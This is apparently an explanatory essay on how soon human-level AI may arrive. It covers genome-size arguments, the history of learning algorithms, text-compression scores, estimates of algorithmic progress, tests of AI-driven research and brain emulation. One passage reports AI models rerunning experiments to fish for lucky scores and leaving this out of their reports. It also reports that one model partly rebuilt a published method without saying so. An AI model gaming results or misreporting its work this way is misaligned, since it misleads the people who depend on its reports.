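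Myers's point about development is more serious. The length of a set of instructions depends on how much is already built into whatever carries them out, and a living cell governed by the laws of chemistry carries out the genome's. A programmer who wanted to use the genome as it stands would have to simulate that chemistry. The simulation might not add much to the length of the program, because the basic laws are short and genes build most of the cell's machinery. But it would be hopelessly slow, and nobody knows how to write it. A practical program would have to describe learning and behaviour directly, and the genome doesn't contain such a program in any form a programmer could read. The genome's size makes it plausible that a short one exists but doesn't prove it.

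### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves raised a different objection in a Technology Review essay. Kurzweil expected the "singularity", when machine intelligence surpasses human abilities, in about 2045. Allen and Greaves thought it would take much longer because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation among neurons they find.

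AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain, by duplicating one, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three routes to be too slow to produce human-level AI by 2045. Duplicating a brain would still require understanding it, because even a good scan doesn't show how the parts behave.

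In his answer, reprinted at length in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil again argued that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every structure in the brain, which would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. He thought the cortex instead repeated roughly a billion similar pattern-recognising units. He wanted researchers to study how the brain's parts process information and borrow the methods, rather than simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He also noted that much of AI had advanced with little insight into how the brain does similar things.

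This is a good answer to the claim that the brain has a vast number of separate designs, but it doesn't show that discovery will be fast, because a system with a short description can still be very hard to work out. AI Impacts found that Allen's case was also incomplete, because he gave no measure of how far brain science had to go or how quickly it was moving, so readers couldn't tell whether slow progress would still be enough by 2045.

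Neuroscience has gone much as Allen and Greaves expected, since there is still no accepted account of how the cortex works. But they also wrote that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software", according to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*. That now looks doubtful, because engineers without such an understanding have built systems that prove major theorems and write programs. They built these systems from scratch, the third route, which Allen and Greaves considered as unpromising as the other two.

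### A short program can take a long time to find

The computer scientist Eric Baum gave a better reason for caution in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?* He agreed that the mind depends on a compact program in the DNA, and thought the program works so well because it is compact. But he argued that evolution needed an enormous amount of computation to find it.

The first half of Baum's argument is a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. There are only about a million programs 20 bits long (2²⁰). Suppose one of them correctly predicts 100 yes-or-no events in a row. A program that guessed would succeed once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, so the chance that any of the million would succeed by luck is less than one in 10²⁴. The successful program has almost certainly captured something real about the events, and it will probably predict the next one too. A program millions of bits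 long, by contrast, could have stored the 100 answers. Baum thinks evolution compressed information about the world into a small genome, so what survived was mostly real structure, and that children learn quickly because they start with it.

The second half concerns how long the search takes. Suppose that exactly one 40-bit program does some job, and the only way to find it is to try them all. There are about 1.1 trillion candidates, so a computer that tests a million a second would need 13 days. Doubling the program's length to 80 bits, which is still only ten bytes, multiplies the time by about a trillion. The same computer would then need 38 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

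Now suppose that each test also shows how many of the 80 bits are correct. The computer can start with any 80 bits, flip each one in turn and keep the changes that improve the score. It will finish in at most 81 tests, which take less than a thousandth of a second. The program is the same length as before, but the search is now trivial because the score measures partial success.

Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, which allow far too many combinations for evolution or engineers to try them all. Evolution must have had partial successes to build on, and it still took hundreds of millions of years and a huge number of animals. Forecasters have since tried to estimate how much computing power that search amounts to. Engineers, unlike evolution, can look for the cause of a failure, as Turing pointed out, and can study brains or train machines on human writing. Nobody knows how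 much of the search these advantages save. The size of the genome alone therefore can't give a date for human-level AI, whether the forecaster is hopeful, like Kurzweil, or cautious, like Baum.

### Squeezing a network through a genome

Zador calls the mismatch between the small genome and the large brain the "genomic bottleneck". Like Baum, he concludes that evolution did much of the learning. Artificial networks of the time needed huge numbers of labelled examples. One system for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million, and a child asking a question every second would take about four months to get as many. Animals need far fewer. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a young mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the burrow typical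 of its own.

Zador therefore doubts that animals rely on a powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers have yet to discover. He thinks animals are born with useful wiring, and that the genome's limited capacity improved this wiring by favouring general rules over quirks. Our genome could have been bigger, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours.

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small "genome" could produce a network that worked before it had learned anything. They gave each artificial neuron a label made of 0s and 1s. A small network could then build a much larger one by using the labels of each pair of neurons to set the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, used the small one to rebuild the large one, and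 repeated the cycle. They then tested the rebuilt network on new examples.

| Task | Weights in the full network | Compression | Accuracy as built | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on all of these. A network of 3.3 million weights still played the video game BeamRider very well from the start after being compressed about 3,500-fold.

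Compression also changed what some networks learned. A simulated cheetah rewarded for speed often learned to slide along on its back or tumble on its head. Cheetahs whose networks were built through the bottleneck ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. For the cheetah, only a 4.9-fold compression was enough to discourage sliding and tumbling.

Other results disappointed the researchers. A network with an innate ability to read digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a blank one. Networks built for the photographs started with a higher score but then learned no faster than a blank network that had reached the same score. Transfer from photographs to house numbers went better, and matched the usual method while passing on 92 times fewer values. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple visual features. Passing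 on only the last two layers made learning slower.

These experiments are good evidence that short recipes exist for networks that do simple tasks. Later work, including *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), got similar results with recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. But a compression of 1,000 or even 3,500 times is far less than the brain's 600,000. The method might scale, because the length of each label grows slowly with the number of neurons. Ten billion neurons would need labels of only 34 bits each. Nobody has shown that such a small recipe would still produce a useful brain.

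The digit experiment also illustrates Baum's point about how much work the search takes. Ordinary training took about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million viewings. Finding the compressed version, which was 322 times shorter, took 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or 5 million viewings, plus the training of the small network. That is more than four times as much work. Evolution's search is harder still, because evolution can't copy what an animal has learned back into the genome, as this procedure did.

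### Byrnes and the brain that learns from scratch

The same arithmetic can support nearly the opposite view. If the genome can't specify the wiring, perhaps most of the brain starts out with no useful knowledge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends this idea in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex and striatum (about 80% together) and the cerebellum (about 10%). He thinks the first outputs of these regions are no more useful to the animal than random ones, like those of an artificial network with random weights. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and steer the rest.

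This differs from the blank-slate theory because the learning parts still inherit their learning algorithms, their large-scale layout and settings such as how fast each region learns. It also allows for instinct. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and is wired directly to another that makes them run away. Byrnes also imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn by trial and error until its brainstem recognised its own song as good. Every member of the species would end up with much the same song, although each had learned it from scratch.

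The colt and the deer mice don't refute Byrnes, because the useful behaviour might come from the brainstem, or from learning that the brainstem guides. An inborn behaviour that the cortex controlled without any learning would be much stronger evidence against him, but it is hard to test for. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborn babies imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and even a newborn may have learned something in the womb. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who say that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. That fits his account, but a cortex that doesn't yet control movement might still contain useful inherited wiring.

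His argument that AI researchers have only a modest amount to reinvent also assumes cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every region of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Without that assumption, the cortex could have 50,000 completely different learning algorithms and still be learning from scratch by his definition, and reinventing them all could take centuries. His evidence for uniformity includes the gradual change from areas with three layers of cells to areas with six, which would be strange if those areas used unrelated algorithms. If the hypothesis is right, someone who understood one region well would already understand much of how the others work.

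In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains to be discovered. He points out that people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Evolution can't have prepared them for rocket engineering specifically, so the brain's methods must be fairly general. He thinks language models lack this core, so he doesn't expect them to reach AGI. By AGI he means, for example, an AI that could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He estimates that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, which means 2030 to 2050, "but who knows really".

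Zador would object that Byrnes puts too little in the starting design. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, and Zador suggests that inborn circuits in the cortex's language areas help children learn to talk. In 2019 he argued that only a machine built much like a brain could match human abilities, and he gave language and common sense as examples of what artificial networks couldn't do. Language models have since learned to converse from random starting weights, so inborn language circuits aren't necessary for that. But the models needed far more words than a child hears, and inborn structure could explain why children need fewer. If so, a programmer who reinvented only the learning algorithm might get a machine that learned much more slowly than a child.

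Some readers of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed for other reasons. One comment quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, much of Byrnes's core is already in use. Another reader asked why anyone should expect the discovery within five or ten years if language models stall, when a field as old as neuroscience hasn't made it yet.

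Byrnes answers part of this by noting that some ideas are simple in hindsight but took a long time to find. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which he said might have an elegant proof nobody had found. The computer-checked proof that Alpöge and Claude completed 17 months later is very long, so it doesn't settle whether an elegant one exists. The comparison supports his claim that the core of intelligence could be both simple and undiscovered. But it gives no reason to prefer 25 years to 100, because the Riemann hypothesis had been unproved since 1859.

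## How long the learning algorithms took to develop

The core of the code that trains a large language model fits in a few hundred lines, yet 79 years passed between the first mathematical model of a neural network, in 1943, and the release of ChatGPT, in 2022. For part of that time nobody had the necessary idea, and for much of the rest people lacked the data or computing power to make it work.

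### From McCulloch and Pitts to ChatGPT

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as on-off switches and argued that a network of them could do simple calculations, but their network could not learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain learns by strengthening the connections it uses. Rosenblatt's perceptron, which followed in 1958, gave each connection a weight and adjusted the weights when its answers were wrong. According to Quanta Magazine, it could predict whether the next hole in a punched card would be on the left or the right. In those fifteen years researchers mainly lacked a rule for learning, although in 1943 they also had hardly any electronic computers to try one on.

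The next step took 28 years. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold, and some very simple rules are beyond it. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. With weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, it needs:

- *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*, so that either input alone switches it on
- *t* ≥ 0, so that it stays off when both inputs are 0
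- *a* + *b* ≤ *t*, so that it stays off when both inputs are 1

But if *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, and *t* isn't negative, then *a* + *b* must also be greater than *t*, so no choice of weights works.

A network with an extra layer of neurons between input and output can follow this rule, but its designer needs to know how much each inner connection contributed to a wrong answer. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, using calculus to find how much a small change to each weight would reduce the error. The neurons must have a graded output, because a small change in a weight usually makes no difference to the output of a neuron that is only on or off. Paul Werbos set out the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, though Quanta Magazine dates it to his work in the 1980s. It became widely known in 1986 through a paper by Geoffrey Hinton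 and his colleagues.

Quanta Magazine also blames slow computers and a lack of funding for the neglect of the perceptron. But the networks in the 1986 paper were so small that the fastest computers of the mid-1960s could have trained them. The main thing missing was therefore the idea, although for the last twelve of the 28 years it existed and hardly anyone used it.

Most of the ideas behind the next breakthrough, AlexNet, were already in place by 1989. That year Yann LeCun and his colleagues used a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. This kind of network detects the same small features, such as edges, at every position in a picture, and its later layers combine them into larger shapes. Neuroscientists had found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex of cats. AlexNet was a much larger convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising photographs.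 It cut the error rate by 37%, according to Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026). Its designers had 1.2 million labelled photographs, from a collection that first appeared in 2009, and graphics chips that did many calculations at once.

Data and computing power were the main shortages between 1986 and 2012, but better training methods would also have helped. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network at its original size and trained it with modern methods. It made 60% fewer errors than the original. Even with those methods, such a small network couldn't have sorted photographs into a thousand categories.

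Progress in language required another idea, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In the mid-2010s, the leading networks for text were LSTMs, which read one word at a time and carried forward a summary of what they had read. A transformer can train on all the words of a passage at once, so it makes much better use of chips that work in parallel. For each word, it calculates how much weight to give to the others. In the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, developers mostly built larger models and trained them on more text, although they also learned to improve a model using people's ratings of its answers.

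Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers and a co-founder of OpenAI, divides the period similarly. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

The gaps between the main steps were 15, 28, 26, 5 and 5 years. Extrapolating from these numbers would be a mistake, because historians choose the steps knowing where they led. It is more useful for a forecaster to know whether the next step needs faster computers or a new idea. Someone who believed in convolutional networks in 1990 could have estimated when computers would be fast enough to run big ones, but nobody in 1960 could have estimated when people would start using backpropagation.

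### Bits per character

Dates don't show how well each method worked. For language, text compression provides a measure that goes back to 1951. The score is the average number of bits needed to store each character:

bits per character = (1/*n*) × Σ −log₂ *p*(next character, given all the earlier ones)

Here *n* is the number of characters, and *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to the character that actually came next. Suppose the text so far is "the " and the next three characters are "cat". The predictor gives "c" a probability of 1/8, then "a" 1/2, then "t" 1/4. Those characters take 3, 1 and 2 bits, for a total of 6 bits, or 2 bits per character.

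Arithmetic coding gets very close to this length in practice. It divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible next characters in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the correct character's part, and divides that part again for the next character. After "cat", the remaining part is 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64 wide, and picking out a range that narrow takes about 6 bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the amount of compression then depends almost entirely on how good the predictions are. Developers minimise this same code length when they train a language model, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the link between prediction and compression back to Shannon.

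In a 1951 experiment, Shannon measured how well people predict English text. He reduced English to 27 characters (the letters and a space) and asked a person to guess each character of a hidden passage, trying again until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. From tests in which people could see the previous 100 characters, he estimated that English contains between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the figure would be 4.75 bits per character. His estimate is a range because he could tell from the guesses which letter a person thought most likely, but not how confident the person was.

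The fairest comparison with Shannon's range uses text8, a sample of Wikipedia with the same 27 characters Shannon used. Vals AI lists 1.19 bits per character for a strong LSTM-type network and 1.085 for Transformer-XL, a transformer from 2019. *LLMZip* (2023) reported 0.71 for LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, on a one-megabyte section of text8. That is near the bottom of Shannon's range, but LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have memorized some of the text. On a passage from another source, the model scored 0.84.

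Compression contests use messier text. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on enwik9, the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood in March 2006. Enwik8 is the first tenth of that file. (A byte of English text is nearly always one character.) The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter set up in 2006, pays people to improve the record. In 2020 its fund rose to €500,000 and its test file became enwik9, which contains about as much text as a person can read in a lifetime, according to Slashdot's *'Hutter Prize' for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge Increased to 500,000€* (2020). Entries had to run on a single processor core and finish within 100 hours.

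The table's figures for gzip, bzip2 and cmix on enwik8 come from *Nacrith*, an article about a compressor that Tacconelli (2026) built around a small language model. The 2023 prize record comes from Slashdot's *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone*.

| Compressor | Text | Bits per byte | Size of program and model included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | enwik8 | 2.92 | No |
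| bzip2 | enwik8 | 2.32 | No |
| cmix | enwik8 | 1.17 | No |
| Nacrith | enwik8 | 0.94 | No |
| Chinchilla, a large language model | enwik9 | 0.66 | No |
| Hutter Prize winner, 2023 | enwik9 | 0.91 | Yes |
| fx2-cmix, Hutter Prize winner, 2024 | enwik9 | 0.88 | Yes |
| cmix | enwik9 | 0.87 | Yes |
| nncp | enwik9 | 0.86 | Yes |

The last column matters because Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the model's size counts, the compressed version of the one-gigabyte file is about 140 times as long as the original. Even Nacrith uses about 500 megabytes of weights to shrink a 100-megabyte file. The pre-trained network in *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission to the Hutter Prize, has only 23,002 bytes of weights.

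Nncp doesn't store any weights. It starts with an untrained transformer, which learns from the file while compressing it, and the decompressor repeats the same training to make the same predictions. Compression and decompression each took about 67 hours. Nncp's score therefore measures how much a program can learn from a billion characters when it starts with almost nothing, while Chinchilla's measures how well a model predicts after training on a large part of the internet. Nncp only just beats cmix, which combines the predictions of many simpler models, so much of a large language model's advantage must come from its earlier training.

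These scores are also a poor test of understanding. Mahoney argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) that ideal compression of text would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. But cmix scores 1.17 on enwik8, inside Shannon's range for people, and it can't hold a conversation. One reason, which Mahoney raised in *Analysis of dataset in the large text compression benchmark* (2006), is that the Wikipedia files contain many tables, links and formatting codes, so their scores aren't comparable with Shannon's. Nacrith scored 0.72 bits per byte, better than its enwik8 score, on a document published after its model's training ended, so the result can't be due to memory.

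Good prediction carries over to some surprising material. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The Chinchilla figures again leave out the size of the model.

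### Better algorithms or more computing power

Language models improved partly because developers spent more on computing and partly because their methods got better. Researchers separate the two by estimating how much less computing power a new method needs to match an older method's score. If it needs half as much, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 2.

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with a formula in which a model's prediction error depends on its number of weights *N* and the amount of training text *D*:

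error = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They then assumed that each year's better methods acted like an increase in *N* and *D*, and fitted the rate of increase to the data. They found that the computing power needed for a given score halved about every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

At this rate, the computing power needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while the computing power actually used in training grew about a million times. Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation because they hadn't observed a reduction that large in their data. In a separate calculation, they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

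Anson Ho has since become more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he concedes that his formula treated every laboratory as equally good at a given date. He also accepts a critic's argument that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computing the older versions needed. Most individual improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but the full combination gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

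The transformer's advantage grew with scale, however. It needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly what it took to train a typical notable model in 2023, though the very largest models used far more:

- replacing LSTMs with transformers saved 352 times
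- dividing computing power better between model size and training text, a change that came with Chinchilla in 2022, saved another 3.7 times
- everything else they counted saved 2.6 times

Together these come to a factor of roughly 3,400 (the paper gives 3,360), or 2.1 per year. The total is uncertain because the experiments used models of at most 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. An earlier version of the paper extended the trend to still larger runs and got more than 20,000. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is better supported because it appears in the experiments themselves.

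If this result holds at larger scales, ideas and computing power are harder to separate than the chronology suggests. A researcher with a small computer would have found the transformer only modestly better than an LSTM, so a shortage of computing power can keep people from recognizing a good idea as well as delay its use. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers, all with the same recent improvement. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, which is zero growth.

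Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined model designs published between 2019 and 2025 with training text from the same years. At the largest scale tested, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, while switching to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The tests used small models and fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and the paper warns that careful selection of text may help large models less. It adds that many design changes were valuable because they let developers train much larger models without the training breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

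Studies that include more recent models have found faster progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measured the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests, but it describes its estimate as quite unreliable.

| Source | Ability measured | Saving in computing power per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Easy multiple-choice questions | 1.6 times |
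| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 2.7 times |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of task | 3.5 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores | about 10 times |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess, all training | about 10 times (2 to 50) |

Ho's guess is higher than his 2024 estimate partly because it covers post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length. For comparison, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress could slow substantially if this growth stopped. Ho notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data could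 sustain progress for a while.

### What brains still do better

Language models need far more text than people do. Leading models train on many trillions of tokens (the units of text they process). If enwik9 is a lifetime's reading and a token is about four characters long, each trillion tokens is about 4,000 lifetimes of reading.

It isn't clear that this gap is closing. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in the last few years, and thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data. Ho and colleagues' formula can't resolve this because it doesn't separate improvements in the text from improvements in learning from it. Progress is clearer in video games and simulated physical tasks, where a 2021 study cited by Ho and colleagues found that the practice needed to reach a given score halved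 every 5 to 18 months.

The comparison with a person is also unfair in one respect if, as Baum and Zador argue, much of the person's learning had already happened through evolution. The same problem affects comparisons of energy use. The researcher Leo Kozachkov told Quanta Magazine that people in the field still debate how to make them.

A second difference is that the brain keeps learning, while developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. The model can still use its current conversation or saved notes, but these don't change its weights. Updating the weights during use is not difficult in itself. Transformer-XL's score on text8 improved by about 4%, from 1.085 to 1.038 bits per character, when it adapted to the text as it went along, and nncp learns entirely this way. Learning for years without losing earlier skills is harder, because neural networks tend to lose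 them when they train on new material. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University has proposed imitating neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how whole regions of the brain behave, but Quanta Magazine describes this as a theory, not a working system.

Brains also use much less power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can use 700. Individual neurons are also more complicated than artificial ones, since imitating one takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. These differences show that present AI isn't brain-like in its details, but not that it needs to be. An AI that used a thousand times a brain's power could still cost less than a skilled worker.

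### Testing whether AI can invent the next method

Human researchers made all the main advances since 1943. If AI systems could take over this work, the past pace would be a poor guide to the future. By late 2026 they were good at improving learning programs with known techniques. Vals AI gave each system a simple program for training a language model and 24 hours with one H100. The original program's model scored 1.37 bits per byte on unseen Wikipedia text. Claude Fable 5.2 brought this down to 0.823, better than the 0.85 that human researchers published in 2019 with a much larger network, though the two tests weren't identical. The best entries used similar combinations of published components.

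Vals AI also asked the systems to write a compressor for enwik8, with the program's size counted toward the compressed size. Fable 5.2 reached 1.2505 bits per byte, slightly worse than nncp's 1.2435. Most of the leading entries mixed the predictions of many simple models, as cmix does. In another test, Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked models to train a small language model in fewer steps. Some made large improvements, but none found a fundamentally new method.

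*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested more directly whether AI models can invent training methods. Owen and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye then compared the improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Both models had finished training too early to have seen SDPO.

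Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after correcting for its method making training much slower and excluding gains the task's rules didn't allow. Without these corrections, a generous estimate is 35%. Sol's method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Both wrote in their working notes that this would exaggerate the results, and Fable 5 described some of the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Mathematical proofs don't have this weakness, because a computer can check every step. But anyone using AI to invent training methods would have to repeat the experiments to check the results, which would take much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

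The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models, so testing them could no longer show whether they would have invented SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, but it still didn't match the original. Neither did Fable 5, even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper to read, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

This test covered one invention, and it was demanding, since most human research projects don't produce anything as good as SDPO either. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. Six weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure, so the 15% figure may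 soon be out of date.

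## Projects to copy a brain directly

Whole brain emulation would avoid reinventing the brain's learning algorithms, because a good enough copy would include them. Its supporters have published schedules that people can check. Researchers have since mapped brains fairly quickly, but turning the maps into models that behave like the original animals has taken much longer than the early plans implied.

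A copy of a brain counts as an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if you asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation could recall the event, because it would contain a copy of the memory.

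### The roadmap of 2008

The best-known plan came out of a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the job into three tasks:

- scan a preserved brain in enough detail to see every connection
- translate the images into a model, by tracing each neuron and working out how it and its connections behave
- run the model on a computer, with a simulated body and surroundings

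Copying a brain directly would not require anyone to understand how it thinks. Similarly, a program can imitate an old games console by reproducing its basic operations, whatever game is running.

The plan assumes that details below some size don't matter individually. That is true of the console, where a programmer can ignore the electric currents and copy only the 0s and 1s, but not of a turbulent fluid, where small eddies change large ones. Nobody knew where the brain's cut-off was, so Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail. For most of these, they estimated when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain at normal speed. They used a fast trend, based on the price of supercomputers, and a slow one, based on ordinary computers.

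| Level | Smallest thing the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, fast trend | Year, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Electrical pulses of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
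| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The level 5 figure, for example, comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments:

10¹⁵ compartments × 1,000 operations × 10,000 updates a second = 10²² operations a second

Most people at the workshop thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was sufficient, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On the slow trend, emulating a human by mid-century requires a budget of $1 billion, which moves the date from 2068 to 2049. The level required matters even more than the budget, since needing level 8 instead of level 4 adds 33 years on the fast trend.

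All these dates are for computers, and the tables have none for translating a scan into a working model, although Sandberg and Bostrom knew that this needed more research. They thought the most likely causes of delay were computing power and money for scanning, and they saw no obstacle to trying to copy an invertebrate's brain right away.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project with the eventual goal of simulating a human brain. In 2006 he said that it "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. Three years later he said "we can do it in 10 years", as quoted in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* BBC's *Artificial brain '10 years away'* reported that he meant a detailed, functional human brain. By then he had built elements of a rat brain.

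When Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain in November 2009, Markram disputed the claim in an open letter to the company. He objected that IBM's model neurons were far too simple, so he knew that a large simulation could still be a poor copy.

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of it in 2015, and his successors concentrated on building shared tools. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online platform for data and models called EBRAINS, two large computers with brain-inspired designs, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing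 for planning epilepsy surgery. These are useful results, but they don't include a simulated human brain. Markram's 2019 date for one was at least seven years too early.

Blue Brain continued separately, and by 2024 it had a model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses (the junctions between neurons). A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. The team had no wiring map of this tissue, so its software placed realistic neuron shapes at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close, and removed the surplus connections. The model reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many different settings can produce similar activity, so the match doesn't prove that the model works as a rat's cortex does.

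### From 302 neurons to a cubic millimetre of mouse

Researchers usually make a wiring map, or connectome, with an electron microscope. They cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them, and use software to follow each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

| Map | Published | Neurons | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
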